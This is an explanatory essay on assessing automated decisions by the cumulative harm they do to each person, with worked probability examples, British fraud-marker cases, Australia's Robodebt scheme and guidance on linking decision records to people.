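# Assessing automated decisions by their cumulative harm to each person

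## Counting harm by decision and by person

Governments, banks, employers and online platforms use software to decide whom to pay, investigate or exclude. They usually rate the software's risk by how much harm one wrong decision would do. A delayed payment or a request for documents looks minor, so the software gets a low rating and few safeguards. But the software may repeat a minor mistake about the same person many times, and that person can lose a home or a job as a result. Assessing automated decisions by cumulative harm means adding up the harm they do to each person over a stated period. The total can help determine how closely humans must supervise the software.

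Suppose a woman on a low income receives a monthly housing benefit, and the agency's software compares her declared earnings with payroll records before each payment. She always declares correctly. In February the software reports a mismatch, holds the payment and asks for payslips. A clerk reads them and releases the money nine days later. The same happens in May and July, with delays of twelve and eight days. In October the software flags her again. She is working nights and sends the payslips late, so the software suspends the claim, and the agency takes 26 days to restore it. The agency counts four corrected mistakes among the thousands it made that year, but the woman has gone 55 days without the benefit, borrowed money from her sister and fallen a month behind on rent.

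### The terms

An automated decision is a decision or action about a person that software takes, or in effect settles, without a human judging the case first. The clerk in the example got involved only afterwards, so all four holds were automated. UK law uses nearly the same definition. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if no human had a meaningful part in taking it. The Act's rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer looks at the case before the decision takes effect and has the authority to change it. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's cases unreviewed.

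An adverse decision is one that burdens a person, such as a hold, a document demand, a suspension, a refusal or a closure. It may be correct, as when a claimant did hide her earnings. A false flag is an adverse decision that wrongly marks someone as suspect or ineligible. An affected person is anyone who bears the consequence, whether or not they hold the account or made the claim. If the woman has two children, her four false flags affect three people, and the agency's file may name only one of them. Cumulative harm is the total harm one person suffers from all adverse decisions within a stated period, including harm that arises only from their combination. The woman's arrears are an example, because no single delay of eight or twelve days would have caused them.

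A risk tier is a risk class that determines which safeguards a system or an action needs. The EU's AI Act uses such tiers. *Risk levels*, by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that "the higher the risk posed by an AI application, the stricter the regulation". *Article 3* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it is. The definition does not include how often the harm reaches the same person.

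An autonomy level is how far a system may act before a human must approve, review or be able to stop it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs every step to an observer who only watches. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, add that what a system can do should not settle what its owner lets it do, and they make the permitted level depend on, among other things, whether people can undo its actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends fitting human oversight to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. These criteria are sensible, but they can miss harm that builds up for one person. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever asks the system for a service, which in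 a benefit office is the agency, so the claimant has no place on their scale. A reversibility test applied to each action also passes any hold that a clerk can lift in nine days, even if it is the fourth on the same claimant.

### Why organisations count decisions

Harm tends to be counted by decision, most obviously because software logs individual events. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events (European Commission, *Article 12*). This duty begins on 2 December 2027 for one class of high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for another (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). A log of events can still be used to count people if each entry includes a stable identifier. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) used a table of 4,197,168 job applications, one per row, and could group them under 3,372,132 applicants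 only because each applicant had a unique ID.

Accuracy tests also count decisions. The US Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* describes the American test of unemployment benefits, which draws weekly random samples of a state's payments and denials. Investigators then reconstruct each case. The standard allocation per state is 360 to 480 payments a year and 150 denials of each of three types. The programme keeps no record of the claimant's benefit history after the sampled week. A 2025 US Department of Labor report for a state labelled "ZZ" covers 132 completed checks from a population of 63,255 denials made for reasons other than earnings history or the way a job ended. An estimated 11.78% of these denials were improper, plus or minus 5.92 percentage points. That is roughly 7,450 improper denials, but the sample does not show whether they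 affected 7,450 people or half as many.

A bigger sample of the same kind would not help much. The *Background information and methodology note* from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions reports a review of 3,998 Universal Credit claims, or 0.07% of the claimant population. A random sample covering so small a share will almost never catch two errors about the same person, however common such pairs are.

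The payment error rate for SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, compares what a household received with what it should have received in one sample month (APHSA, *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate*, 2026). Many states must soon pay a share of benefit costs that depends on this rate. *Is This Working?*, by Zielinskie, Esty and colleagues, estimates the extra cost to the states at $10 billion a year from October 2027. State treasurers therefore have a strong reason to want a lower rate. One way to lower it is to check households more often, but each extra check is another chance to flag a household wrongly.

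The decision is the right unit for measuring how much public money was misspent or whether this year's software beats last year's, and a random sample of decisions is an easy way to count. Statisticians also use this unit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) assigns a loss to each kind of correct and incorrect decision, then adds up the losses across cases. In that total, four false flags about one woman count the same as one false flag about each of four women.

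Employers already know how to count by person when the employee is at fault. One of the ICO's examples is a clocking-in system that flags an employee for being late a set number of times. Counting the software's own mistakes about that employee would need no more technology than this.

### 100,000 people and 12,000 false flags

If an agency's software checks 100,000 people once a month for a year, it makes 1.2 million checks. If all of those people are entitled to what they receive, every flag is false, and flagging 1% of checks produces 12,000 false flags. The 1% rate alone does not determine how many people are wrongly flagged three or more times.

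Assume to begin with that everyone faces the same 1% rate and that a flag in one month makes a flag in another neither more nor less likely. The number of flags per person then follows the binomial distribution. With a rate of $p$ per check, the chance of exactly $k$ flags in 12 checks is

$$P(k)=\binom{12}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{12-k}$$

For $p = 0.01$ this gives 0.8863849 for no flags, 0.1074406 for one and 0.0059689 for two. The remaining 0.0002056 is the chance of three or more, so about 21 in 100,000 people would be flagged that often in a year by luck alone. This spread is the independence baseline, meaning the spread of outcomes across people that would be expected if each decision about a person were unrelated to the others.

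Now suppose that 2% of the people, or 2,000, face a false-flag rate of 30%, perhaps because something in their records repeatedly triggers false flags. They receive 2,000 × 12 × 0.30 = 7,200 false flags. If the total stays at 12,000, the other 98,000 people receive 4,800 false flags in 1,176,000 checks, a rate of about 0.41%. A person with a 30% rate has a 0.0138 chance of no false flags, 0.0712 of one and 0.1678 of two. The chance of three or more is therefore about 0.747, which gives 1,494 of the 2,000 people. Between one and two of the other 98,000 also receive three or more. The total is about 1,496 people, some seventy times the baseline.

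| | Everyone at 1% | 2% of people at 30%, the rest at about 0.41% |
|---|---|---|
| False flags in the year | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| People with none | 88,638 | 93,334 |
| People with one | 10,744 | 4,731 |
| People with two | 597 | 439 |
| People with three or more | 21 | 1,496 |

In the concentrated column, nearly 4,700 more people get through the year without a false flag, but fewer than 1,500 people receive more than half of all the flags, as the bottom of the table shows. The 2% and the 30% are invented, and a reader may doubt that any real system is so lopsided, but the average does not rule out worse. With 12,000 false flags and an average rate of 1%, the flags could fall on 12,000 different people once each, so that nobody reaches three, or on 4,000 people exactly three times each.

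*Quantifying Harm* (2022) describes a policy by a list of probabilities, one for each individual, and notes that people may feel very differently about two policies with the same expected harm. In the agency's case, the expected number of flags is twelve times the sum of the list, so moving risk from one person to another does not change that number. At low rates, however, a person's chance of three or more flags grows roughly with the cube of their rate, $p$, so someone whose rate rises from 1% to 3% becomes about 24 times as likely to reach three. If the same two percentage points are taken from other people, a little from each, the total fall in their chances is far smaller than the rise in hers.

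Criminologists settled this problem decades ago by publishing two numbers. Farrell and Bouloukos define the incidence rate as crimes per head and the prevalence rate as victims per head, and derive a rate of repeats from the two. *Preventing repeat and near repeat crime concentrations* (Farrell and Pease, 2017) reproduces American survey figures in which 8.5 people in 100 were assaulted within a year, but there were 37.4 assaults per 100 people. The first assault on each victim accounts for 8.5 of those, so the other 28.9, or 77.3%, were repeats. The same subtraction works for the agency. With everyone at 1%, about 11,360 people share the 12,000 flags and 5% of flags are repeats; in the concentrated case, about 6,670 people share them and 44% are repeats. Burglars and abusers return to a victim on purpose and software does not, so the crime figures are no guide to how concentrated its errors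 will be. The method still applies, as do two of Farrell and Pease's warnings. The UK Home Office counted at most five crimes against any one victim, which erased the worst cases from its statistics. A one-year window also splits some series, so a claimant with holds in November, December and January has two in one year's count and one in the next.

A fall in the average error rate also does not prove that the people who suffer the most errors are better off. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of commercial models for text, images and speech, in which a model's gains in accuracy went to people whom the other models already classified correctly. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) had similarly warned that good overall accuracy can hide individuals whom every system fails.

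### Three patterns of harm

Many people may each suffer one harm, which is roughly what happens when everyone faces the 1% rate. About 10,700 people lose a few days' money once, and most probably forget it. The total harm may still be large and may justify better software or a faster help line, but no one has a bad year because of it.

One person may suffer many separate errors, as the woman with the housing benefit did. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and colleagues (2021), in *Precarity*, argue that seeing this pattern in a person's life requires adding up the decisions about that individual over time, rather than adding up decisions over a population. They also point out that someone in a less secure position recovers less well from the same negative decision. The woman's fourth hold, for example, came when the first three had already drained her bank balance.

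A single error may also set off several harms to one person. The ICO notes that an automated freeze on a bank account for suspected fraud may have "knock-on effects elsewhere". For example, the freeze might stop a rent payment, leading the landlord to add a late fee and a lender who sees the missed payment to turn down a loan. Only the bank made a mistake, since the rent really was late. The count of false flags for that person would be one, and the landlord's and lender's error rates would stay at zero. Cumulative harm therefore includes all adverse decisions about a person, not only the false ones.

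All three patterns can produce an average error rate of 1%. Sorting the decisions by person distinguishes the first pattern from the other two, but doesn't distinguish the second from the third. Four adverse decisions under one claimant number could be four separate mistakes, or the result of one mistake in February that nobody removed from the file. To find out which, an investigator has to ask whether each later decision would still have happened if someone had corrected the first error.

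## Tracing how errors reach the same person again

Assessing cumulative harm begins with a map of how one error about a person can lead to another. The map shows every adverse decision about the person, the records each decision left, and the organisations that can read those records. An arrow joins two decisions if the earlier one, or its cause, made the later one more likely. An organisation should draw the map before it counts anything, because the arrows often lead to decisions that aren't in its own files. A bank that counted only its own account closures would miss the refusals its fraud report caused at other banks.

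Two errors about the same person may share a cause, such as a lasting trait that software misreads or a model that several organisations use. Correcting the earlier decision then does nothing to prevent the later one. Alternatively, the earlier error may produce the later one through a shared database, an old flag in a file or a link between accounts. A quick correction then helps, provided it reaches everyone who received the error.

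### Five routes

Software can misread something about a person that stays the same between checks, such as an irregular income, a common name or a job that involves travel. Suppose the woman with the housing benefit works night shifts in some months, and her employer enters the extra pay in the payroll records a month late. She declares it in the month she earns it, so the two figures differ and the software holds the payment. The clerk who releases the money corrects only that one decision. The comparison rule and the employer's late entries don't change, so the software will flag her again after her next night shifts, even if clerks decide every one of her cases correctly.

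Organisations that use the same model, or buy checks from the same vendor, can repeat an error without exchanging any information about the person. For example, a lender may refuse a loan because its vendor wrongly reports the applicant's genuine bank statement as altered. Not knowing why, the applicant may send the same statement to another lender that uses the same vendor, and be refused again. If five lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of sound applicants, and their errors are unrelated, about 3 in 10 million sound applicants who try all five will be refused by all of them. If all five lenders act on one model's output, the figure is 1 in 20. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. Hiring software shared by many employers is a well-studied example.

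Errors can spread openly through a shared database. One organisation files a warning about a person, and others find it when that person applies to them. Each may be following its own rules correctly when it refuses the person or asks for more evidence. If the first organisation later withdraws the warning, the refusals already issued by others still stand. Ordinary data can spread errors in the same way, as when the UK tax authority suspended child benefit because of incomplete travel records.

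Within a single organisation, an old flag can also count against someone. The software flags a claimant by mistake, and a clerk releases the payment and closes the case. The flag stays in the file as a past alert, and the model that scores the next check treats past alerts as a sign of risk, so the claimant's score is higher than it would have been without the mistake. If the software flags her again, the file holds two alerts, and a clerk may reasonably wonder why her name keeps coming up. Developers can make this worse by training the next version of the model on old flags as if each one were a proven fraud.

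The effect can be large even when everyone starts out equal. Take the 100,000 people from the earlier example, all starting at the 1% monthly rate, and let one flag raise a person's rate to 10% for the rest of the year. If the first flag comes in month $t$, there are $12-t$ checks left, and the person needs at least two more flags to reach three. The chance of three or more flags in the year is

$$P(\ge 3)=\sum_{t=1}^{10}(0.99)^{t-1}(0.01)\,\Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(12-t,\;0.10)\ge 2\big]\approx 0.0138$$

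where $\mathrm{Bin}(n, q)$ is the number of flags in $n$ checks at rate $q$. About 1,380 people reach three flags, against 21 without the feedback. The number of people with at least one flag stays at about 11,360, because nothing changes for anyone until their first flag, and the average false-flag rate rises only from 1% to about 1.5%. The 10% is an invented figure, and a real system might add much less. But the result is close to the 1,496 people in the earlier example, where the cause was that 2% of people had a lasting trait the software misread. The two causes need different repairs. An agency can find out which one is at work by rerunning the later checks with the old flags deleted from the file and seeing which of the later flags disappear.

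Links between accounts can spread a single finding even further. Platforms and banks connect accounts that share a phone number, a device, a payment card or a sign-in. When software finds a violation on one account, a rule may close the others too, partly because banned users often come back under another name. Even a correct finding can then harm someone who did nothing wrong. If a teenager breaks the rules on a family tablet and the platform also closes a parent's account, the parent loses email and photos. One sign-in may also cover several services, so closing one account takes away all of them.

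| Route | What carries the error | Does correcting the earlier decision prevent the later one? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting trait | A fact about the person that the software misreads | No, someone has to change the rule or model |
| Same model or vendor | The same software at several organisations | No, unless the vendor corrects it for all of them |
| Shared database | An entry that other organisations can read | Only if the entry disappears before they act on it |
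| Past flag as evidence | An old flag in the organisation's own file | Only if someone also deletes or annotates the flag |
| Linked accounts | A shared phone number, device, card or sign-in | Only if the correction comes before the other closures |

### Fraud markers at British banks

A fraud marker is an entry in a shared database that warns other organisations about a person. Cifas, a not-for-profit body whose members include banks and public authorities, is the largest operator of such databases in Britain. Its members file the markers themselves. A firm needs reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted fraud or a financial crime, and its evidence must be clear, relevant and rigorous, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Fraud markers*. The ombudsman service settles disputes between customers and financial firms and publishes its decisions without the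 customers' names. Members filed more than 444,000 cases to the main Cifas database in 2025, according to the law firm Gherson's summary, *What is Fraudscape 2026, what does it tell us about increasing fraud* (2026).

How long a marker lasts depends on its category. The periods below come from Cifas and *What are CIFAS Markers?*, a guide by another law firm, Britton and Time.

| Category | What it records | How long it lasts |
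|---|---|---|
| Application fraud | A credit application with a correct name but false details | Up to 6 years |
| First-party fraud | A customer who never meant to pay for goods | Up to 6 years |
| Insurance claims fraud | Incorrect information in a claim | Up to 6 years |
| Facility takeover | Someone else's unauthorised use of an account | Up to 6 years |
| Protective Registration | A request by a person who fears fraud | 2 years |
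| Victim of Impersonation | A lender's protective entry for an identity-fraud victim | 13 months |
| Victim of Takeover | A protective entry for the victim of an account takeover | 13 months |

Errors can also reach a person again through National Hunter, a database lenders use to share application data. According to the debt-advice site Debt Camel, it keeps an entry for six months if the lender had no concerns, three years if the lender found an inconsistency and six years if the lender marked the application for referral. One application can therefore leave a person with entries in both Cifas and National Hunter that expire at different times.

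Many people find out about a Cifas marker only after several refusals. The lender that files it does not have to tell them, as Asher (2022) explains in *A guide to Cifas marker removal*. The marker appears on their credit report only if it records them as a victim. Anyone can ask Cifas for a free copy of their records, but they first have to suspect that a marker exists.

Other members decide for themselves what to do when they find a marker. In its standard notice to applicants, Cifas warns that a fraud record "may result in others refusing to provide services, financing or employment". The notice also allows for automated decisions, in which a member's software may classify someone as a fraud risk because their behaviour resembles known fraud or doesn't fit what they submitted before. Even a correct and sympathetic record has drawbacks. If a bank records that a customer fell for a scam,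 other payment providers may add safeguards to that customer's accounts, and the record can last six years. Those safeguards may well be worth having, but any payment delays they cause still count towards the customer's total harm.

Four ombudsman decisions show how the routes work in practice. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5574264* concerns Mr M, who applied twice to Cynergy Bank in August 2024. The bank refused both times. It could see a marker that another firm had filed on 1 August, but the decision does not establish whether that marker influenced the refusals. Cynergy then filed its own marker, which it later admitted was an administrative error. According to its records, the marker was on the database from 1 October to 4 December. The other firm removed its marker in January 2025, and the ombudsman made no finding on whether that marker was justified.

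Mr M asked Cynergy for compensation and got nothing. The ombudsman accepted that the bank was wrong but reasoned that a second marker would have done him no further harm while the first was there. This reasoning is sensible for a single complaint about a single firm, but the other firm could make the same argument about the nine weeks in which both markers stood, and then neither would be responsible for any refusal in that period. This is a weakness in asking whether a later decision would still have happened without the earlier error. When two errors overlap and either would have been enough to cause the decision, the investigator has to ask what would have happened without both. The ombudsman's procedures make this harder, because the service judges complaints against firms that file markers and has no power over the agencies that hold them.

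In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5919264*, HSBC treated an old record of a debt that may not have been a man's own as evidence against him. Criminals had stolen his phone and, he said, opened accounts, loans and policies in his name. When he applied to HSBC in 2024, he left out an address where he had stayed briefly with relatives, though he had given it on an application in October 2023. HSBC found a debt in his name at that address, concluded that he was hiding it, closed his new account and filed a marker without asking him to explain. He discovered the marker when he had trouble arranging insurance. The ombudsman found that HSBC had not shown the debt was his and ordered the bank to remove the marker and pay him £200. A map of this case needs at least two arrows, one from the disputed debt to the marker and one from the marker to other firms. The strength of the second is uncertain,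 because the ombudsman thought the identity theft itself had probably caused much of the man's difficulty with credit.

In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6094320*, Virgin Money refused a landlord, Mr L, a mortgage in February 2024 and filed a marker for altered documents because an outside check had reported that his bank statement was not genuine. A year later he sent an identical copy, which passed the same check. The bank removed the marker but had kept no record of the first check, so nobody could establish whether the bank or its source had made the mistake. If the source was a vendor that other lenders also used, they could have received the same wrong answer, but the decision does not name the source, so this is a guess. Mr L said that other lenders had turned him down because of the marker and that he had lost about £125,000. The ombudsman was not persuaded, partly because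 lenders had made two mortgage offers while the marker was in place, and awarded £250.

Some of the losses Mr L claimed belonged to companies he owned, and the ombudsman could not consider those. But a marker on a person can plausibly affect a business. When a company's applications keep being declined, Cifas advises each director to request their personal records. An investigator who searches only under the company's name would miss a marker on a director.

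One event can also leave several markers. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5989298*, TSB filed two after a single account application. One lasted six years and warned other lenders about the details. The other lasted 13 months and was meant to protect the person whose identity someone might have stolen. The applicant and the supposed victim were the same man. The ombudsman concluded that he had probably just failed a credit check, which left no basis for the six-year marker. The man was not blameless, because he had misled the bank about whether he had applied, but his case shows why the number of markers should not be treated as the number of errors.

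None of the four decisions establishes whether software or an employee filed the marker, so they are better evidence of how a flag spreads than of how often automation starts it. Mr M's two refusals and two markers are the clearest count for one person. The 2025 total of 444,000 filings counts cases, not people, and there appears to be no published figure for how many people have two or more markers.

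### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and is the clearest large example of software misreading a lasting trait. The welfare agency, now called Services Australia, pays benefits according to what a person earns each fortnight, while the tax office holds annual figures. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's report *Services Australia’s Income Compliance Program* (Manthorpe, 2021), staff investigated about 20,000 of the highest-risk mismatches between the two a year before the scheme began. They could ask employers for the missing details, and they spread annual income evenly over the fortnights only as a last resort.

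The new scheme made that last resort routine. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021) sets out the steps in approving the first settlement with the people affected. The software divided the tax office's income figure into equal fortnightly amounts and compared them with what the person had reported. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the software sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct their income. People often struggled to find payslips from years earlier. If they sent too little or nothing by the deadline, the software used the equal amounts as their income, calculated a debt and sent a demand.

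For example, a woman earns A\$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit, then has no work for the other 13 fortnights and claims the full amount. The software spreads her A\$13,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, so it finds A\$500 of undeclared income in each fortnight for which she truthfully reported none. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A\$100 (a rate invented for this example), she appears to owe A\$200 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A\$2,600 in total. She owes nothing, even though the tax office's figure was correct. If she works the same way the next year, she appears to owe another A\$2,600.

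Murphy thought the flaw in averaging should have been obvious, since many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. A tribunal that reviewed individual debts rejected averaging in about 29 decisions up to May 2017, but the scheme continued for another two and a half years. Each ruling could help the person who had appealed, but averaging stayed in place and would produce another error the next time it was applied to an irregular income.

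One debt could also lead to further adverse decisions. The government could add a penalty, deduct money from later benefits, seize tax refunds or take money from a bank account. Manthorpe also criticised the agency for not doing enough to stop invalid debts from blocking people's requests for advance payments. On the map, this is a past flag counting against someone in a new decision. There is no similar evidence for linked accounts or for a vendor shared with other organisations.

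From September 2016, software did most of the matching and averaging and sent most of the demands, but people had decided to stop asking employers and rely on averages. In the scheme's first year, staff worked through about 100,000 mismatches by hand, following the method planned for the software. Those cases were not automated decisions, though the people who received the demands would hardly have noticed the difference. Adding a human reviewer who applied the same rule would therefore not have fixed the problem.

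Separating wrong debts from right ones is harder than the scheme's reputation suggests. The government admitted that it had no legal basis for debts based only on averaging, but some of the people who received them may still have been overpaid. In its defence, the government argued that four of the six people leading the lawsuit owed something. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the case had debts that the agency had calculated, or later recalculated, from payslips, bank statements and similar evidence. An averaged debt against someone who had been overpaid was unlawful, but it wasn't a false flag in the sense used here.

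The official totals give a rough idea of how often the scheme reached the same person. In May 2020 the responsible minister announced that 470,000 debts had affected 373,000 people, according to nestegg's *Government to repay $721 million generated via robodebt*. That is an average of 1.26 debts per person. Subtracting one debt for each person leaves 97,000 repeat debts, about 21% of the total, so at most 26% of the people had more than one. Manthorpe reports that the agency had found 525,648 averaged debts by August 2020. Dividing that by the 433,000 people in Murphy's judgment gives 1.21 debts each, although the two figures come from separate counts and may not cover exactly the same cases. The government's later figure of more than 500,000 victims, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, would bring the ratio close to one.

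These ratios cannot show whether the debts were concentrated. A ratio of 1.26 could mean that 97,000 people had two debts each, or that a much smaller group had five or six. No breakdown appears to have been published. Even the totals took months to produce, because the agency's system had no field that marked a debt as averaged, and staff had to examine the debts one by one. The agency kept collecting each debt until someone had classified it.

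Individual histories also lack detail. Katherine Prygodicz, who led the lawsuit, was "twice chased for a debt of more than \$14,000", according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). This could mean two debts or one debt pursued twice. Steven Fritze, another lead applicant, had at least two debt periods, but the debt for the second seems not to have come from averaging. Counting him as a victim of two averaging errors would be wrong, but leaving out the second demand would understate what he had to deal with.

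A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, condemned the scheme in July 2023, and the government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations at least in principle, according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Documents uncovered by the inquiry led to a new settlement, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. According to Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the settlement provides up to A\$475 million in compensation on top of the A\$112 million agreed earlier. The last payments are due by the end of July 2028. Someone whose debts fall into several categories gets the standard payment only for the highest-paying one, so that payment does not rise with the number of debts.

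### A closed Amazon account

In *Amazon deleted his 25-year history. Here is how he got it back*, the consumer journalist Elliott (2026) describes the case of Rafael Guimaraes, a business jet pilot based in Brazil who had used the same Amazon account for 25 years. While he was in Costa Rica, a \$650 card payment failed, although his bank told him it had no block or fraud flag on the card. A \$35 purchase went through, but after he tried larger amounts again, Amazon put the account on hold. It then restored his access by email. Guimaraes placed 11 small orders, hoping to avoid the fraud checks, and an hour later Amazon closed the account permanently. He lost his Prime membership and a Kindle library built up over two decades.

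When he tried to recover the account, the American site sent him a verification code from Amazon's German site and asked for a phone number he had never owned. American staff referred him to their German colleagues, who referred him back. He offered identity documents and bank statements, but Amazon did not take up the offer. According to the headline, he eventually got his history back.

The errors may have reached him by several routes. The most likely starting point is a lasting trait, because a pilot who uses an American card abroad, with several delivery addresses and accounts in four countries, will look unusual in a fraud check every time he travels. The earlier hold may have counted against him when Amazon closed the account, and his burst of small orders in response to it may have made things worse by resembling someone testing a stolen card, though neither is proven. Amazon may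 also have confused his records with another customer's, which could explain the unfamiliar phone number. The best-documented route is the link between services, because one closure took away his shopping account, his membership and his books. The case is weaker evidence that a closure can spread from one account to another.

Elliott attributes the hold and the closure to software, but this is an inference, since Amazon gave Guimaraes no explanation. The customer service staff he reached became involved afterwards and repeated the result. Without Amazon's reasons, it is also unclear whether the flags were false, though little in the account of events points to fraud by Guimaraes. He faced at least two adverse decisions from Amazon, the hold and the permanent closure, in addition to the failed payments. There appears to be no public figure for how many customers go through such a sequence,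 or how many of them lose purchases.

### A checklist for the map

1. Choose a real person with several adverse decisions and list the decisions in date order, including those by other organisations. Ask the person, because the files will not contain all of them.
2. For each decision, record whether software or a human took it, and whether anyone judged the case before it took effect.
3. Mark each decision as correct, false or unknown. Note separately any decision that was unlawful but may have reached the right result.
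4. List every record the decision left behind, who can read it and when it expires.
5. Check each pair of decisions for all five routes: a lasting trait, the same model or vendor, a shared database, a past flag and linked accounts.
6. Ask whether the later decision would still have happened without the earlier error. If two errors overlap, remove both before answering.
7. Label each arrow as proven, plausible or ruled out, and write down what evidence would settle the plausible ones.
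8. Follow a correction along the same arrows and mark every place where it stops.

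## Linking decisions to the people they affect

An investigator can map one person's case by hand, but counting harm across everyone an organisation deals with requires a permanent record that links each decision to a person. Few systems produce such a record by default. For the woman with the housing benefit, the holds may be recorded in the payment system, the payslips in a document store and the suspension in the claims file, each under a different reference number.

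### What goes into the record

The simplest design keeps a list of people, a list of decisions, and a third list that joins them. Each line of the third list gives one decision, one person and that person's role, such as claimant, partner, child or employee. If the woman has two children, her four adverse decisions produce twelve lines. The agency can still count four decisions, but it can also count by child, which matters when households overlap. For example, if software wrongly holds each parent's benefit twice in a year, a boy who lives half the week with each parent is affected by four holds, although neither parent has more than two.

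An organisation does not know everyone its decisions affect. A benefit agency usually has the names of a claimant's children, because they affect the award. A bank that freezes a small firm's account has no list of the twelve employees who miss their wages, and no good reason to collect one. It can record "12 employees, unnamed". The number of people harmed will be about right, but the record won't show whether one of the twelve also had her own account frozen. A reasonable rule is to name only people already on file for another purpose, and to count the rest.

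The record should include every adverse decision, even one that comes without a letter or a right of appeal. In the woman's case, the October suspension was probably the only formal decision. If the agency leaves out the three holds, she appears to have had only one bad month. Bommasani and colleagues similarly counted "do not recommend" as a rejection in their hiring data because a hiring manager was unlikely to look any further. The record should also include abandoned claims. The US Department of Labor removes denied claims from its accuracy samples if the claimant withdrew them, so its error rate excludes people who gave up. The agency should also keep a yearly total of the checks on each person that found nothing, because three flags in 12 checks mean something different from three flags in 300.

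A rolling twelve-month total avoids splitting a series of decisions at New Year. Each entry needs an end date as well as a start date, so that a decision counts for as long as it affects the person. Otherwise a six-year fraud marker from 2021 would disappear from the count in 2022, while lenders were still turning the person down because of it.

| Field | What it holds | The woman's October entry |
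|---|---|---|
| Person and role | A code for the person and their part in the case | Claimant, with a separate line for each child |
| Event | Hold, document demand, suspension, refusal or closure | Suspension |
| Cause | What triggered the decision and, once known, what went wrong | Late payroll entry, then late payslips |
| Severity | The money or service the person lost | One month's housing benefit |
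| Duration | Start and end dates | 26 days |
| Outcome on review | Correct, false, unclear or never reviewed | False |
| Organisation | Who decided, and who supplied the data or software | The agency, with the employer's payroll data |
| Earlier decision | Any earlier entry that contributed to this one | None known |

The severity field should record facts, such as a nine-day delay, and the scoring should come later, since people may change their minds about how bad such a delay is. "Never reviewed" needs its own value, because if a blank counts as correct, every uncontested mistake will lower the agency's reported error rate.

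American unemployment benefits show how useful the cause field can be. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) examined claims that states denied because they decided the claimant's past earnings were too low. In Georgia, 34.81% of these denials were improper in 2023, compared with 11.26% nationally. Wrong wage records accounted for 98.29% of Georgia's errors in this type of denial. The state could see from the cause codes that it should start with wage records, whereas the error rate alone would have shown only that it had a problem.

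### Matching entries to one person

Record linkage means matching entries that belong to the same person. It is easy when every entry includes a reliable ID number for that person. Otherwise, software has to compare names, birth dates and addresses. Because people move or change their names, and clerks make typing errors, the software can mistake one person for two or two people for one.

Suppose five people receive eight false flags in a year. Anna receives four, two under her maiden name and two under her married name. Ben and Bill are twins who share a first initial, surname and birth date.

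| State of the file | False flags per person in the file | People with three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Anna 4, Ben 2, Bill 1, Cara 1, Dan 0 | 1 |
| Anna split | Anna 2, Anna 2, Ben 2, Bill 1, Cara 1, Dan 0 | 0 |
| Ben and Bill merged | Anna 4, Ben/Bill 3, Cara 1, Dan 0 | 2 |
| Both mistakes | Anna 2, Anna 2, Ben/Bill 3, Cara 1, Dan 0 | 1 |

Every row totals eight flags, so checking the total will not reveal either mistake. The last row is the most misleading because it shows the right number of people with repeated flags but the wrong person.

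Splitting can also hide a lot of harm in a large file. In the earlier example, 2,000 people faced a 30% false-flag rate, and about 1,494 of them had three or more flags in a year. Suppose all 2,000 move house in July and receive new reference numbers. Each number then covers six checks, and the chance of two flags or fewer in six checks is 0.7443. The chance that at least one of a person's two numbers shows three or more is

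$$1-0.7443^2\approx 0.446$$

About 890 people would still be counted as repeatedly flagged, and about 600 would be missed. Merging different people's records distorts the total less when flags are rare. If the software merged 2,000 people flagged at a 1% rate into 1,000 random pairs, it would add only one or two false cases of repeated harm.

Neither mistake is likely to be random, though. People who move often, or whose names clerks spell in several ways, are easier to split, and the same untidy records may be what triggers their false flags. People with common names are easier to merge. Suppose an agency has 100,000 claimants and finds two entries with the same surname and birth date but different addresses. Assume that if both entries belong to one person, the surname will agree 95% of the time, the birth date 97% of the time, and the address will differ 20% of the time. The chance of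 this pattern is then 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.20, or about 0.184. If 1,000 claimants have that surname and 1 in 25,000 people share any given birth date, the expected number of strangers who match on both is 1,000 ÷ 25,000, or 0.04. Nearly all of them will have a different address. The probability that the two entries belong to one person is therefore

$$\frac{0.184}{0.184+0.04}\approx 0.82$$

For a surname that only ten claimants share, the same calculation gives 99.8%. A rule that accepted every such match would be wrong about one time in six for the common name and almost never for the rare one.

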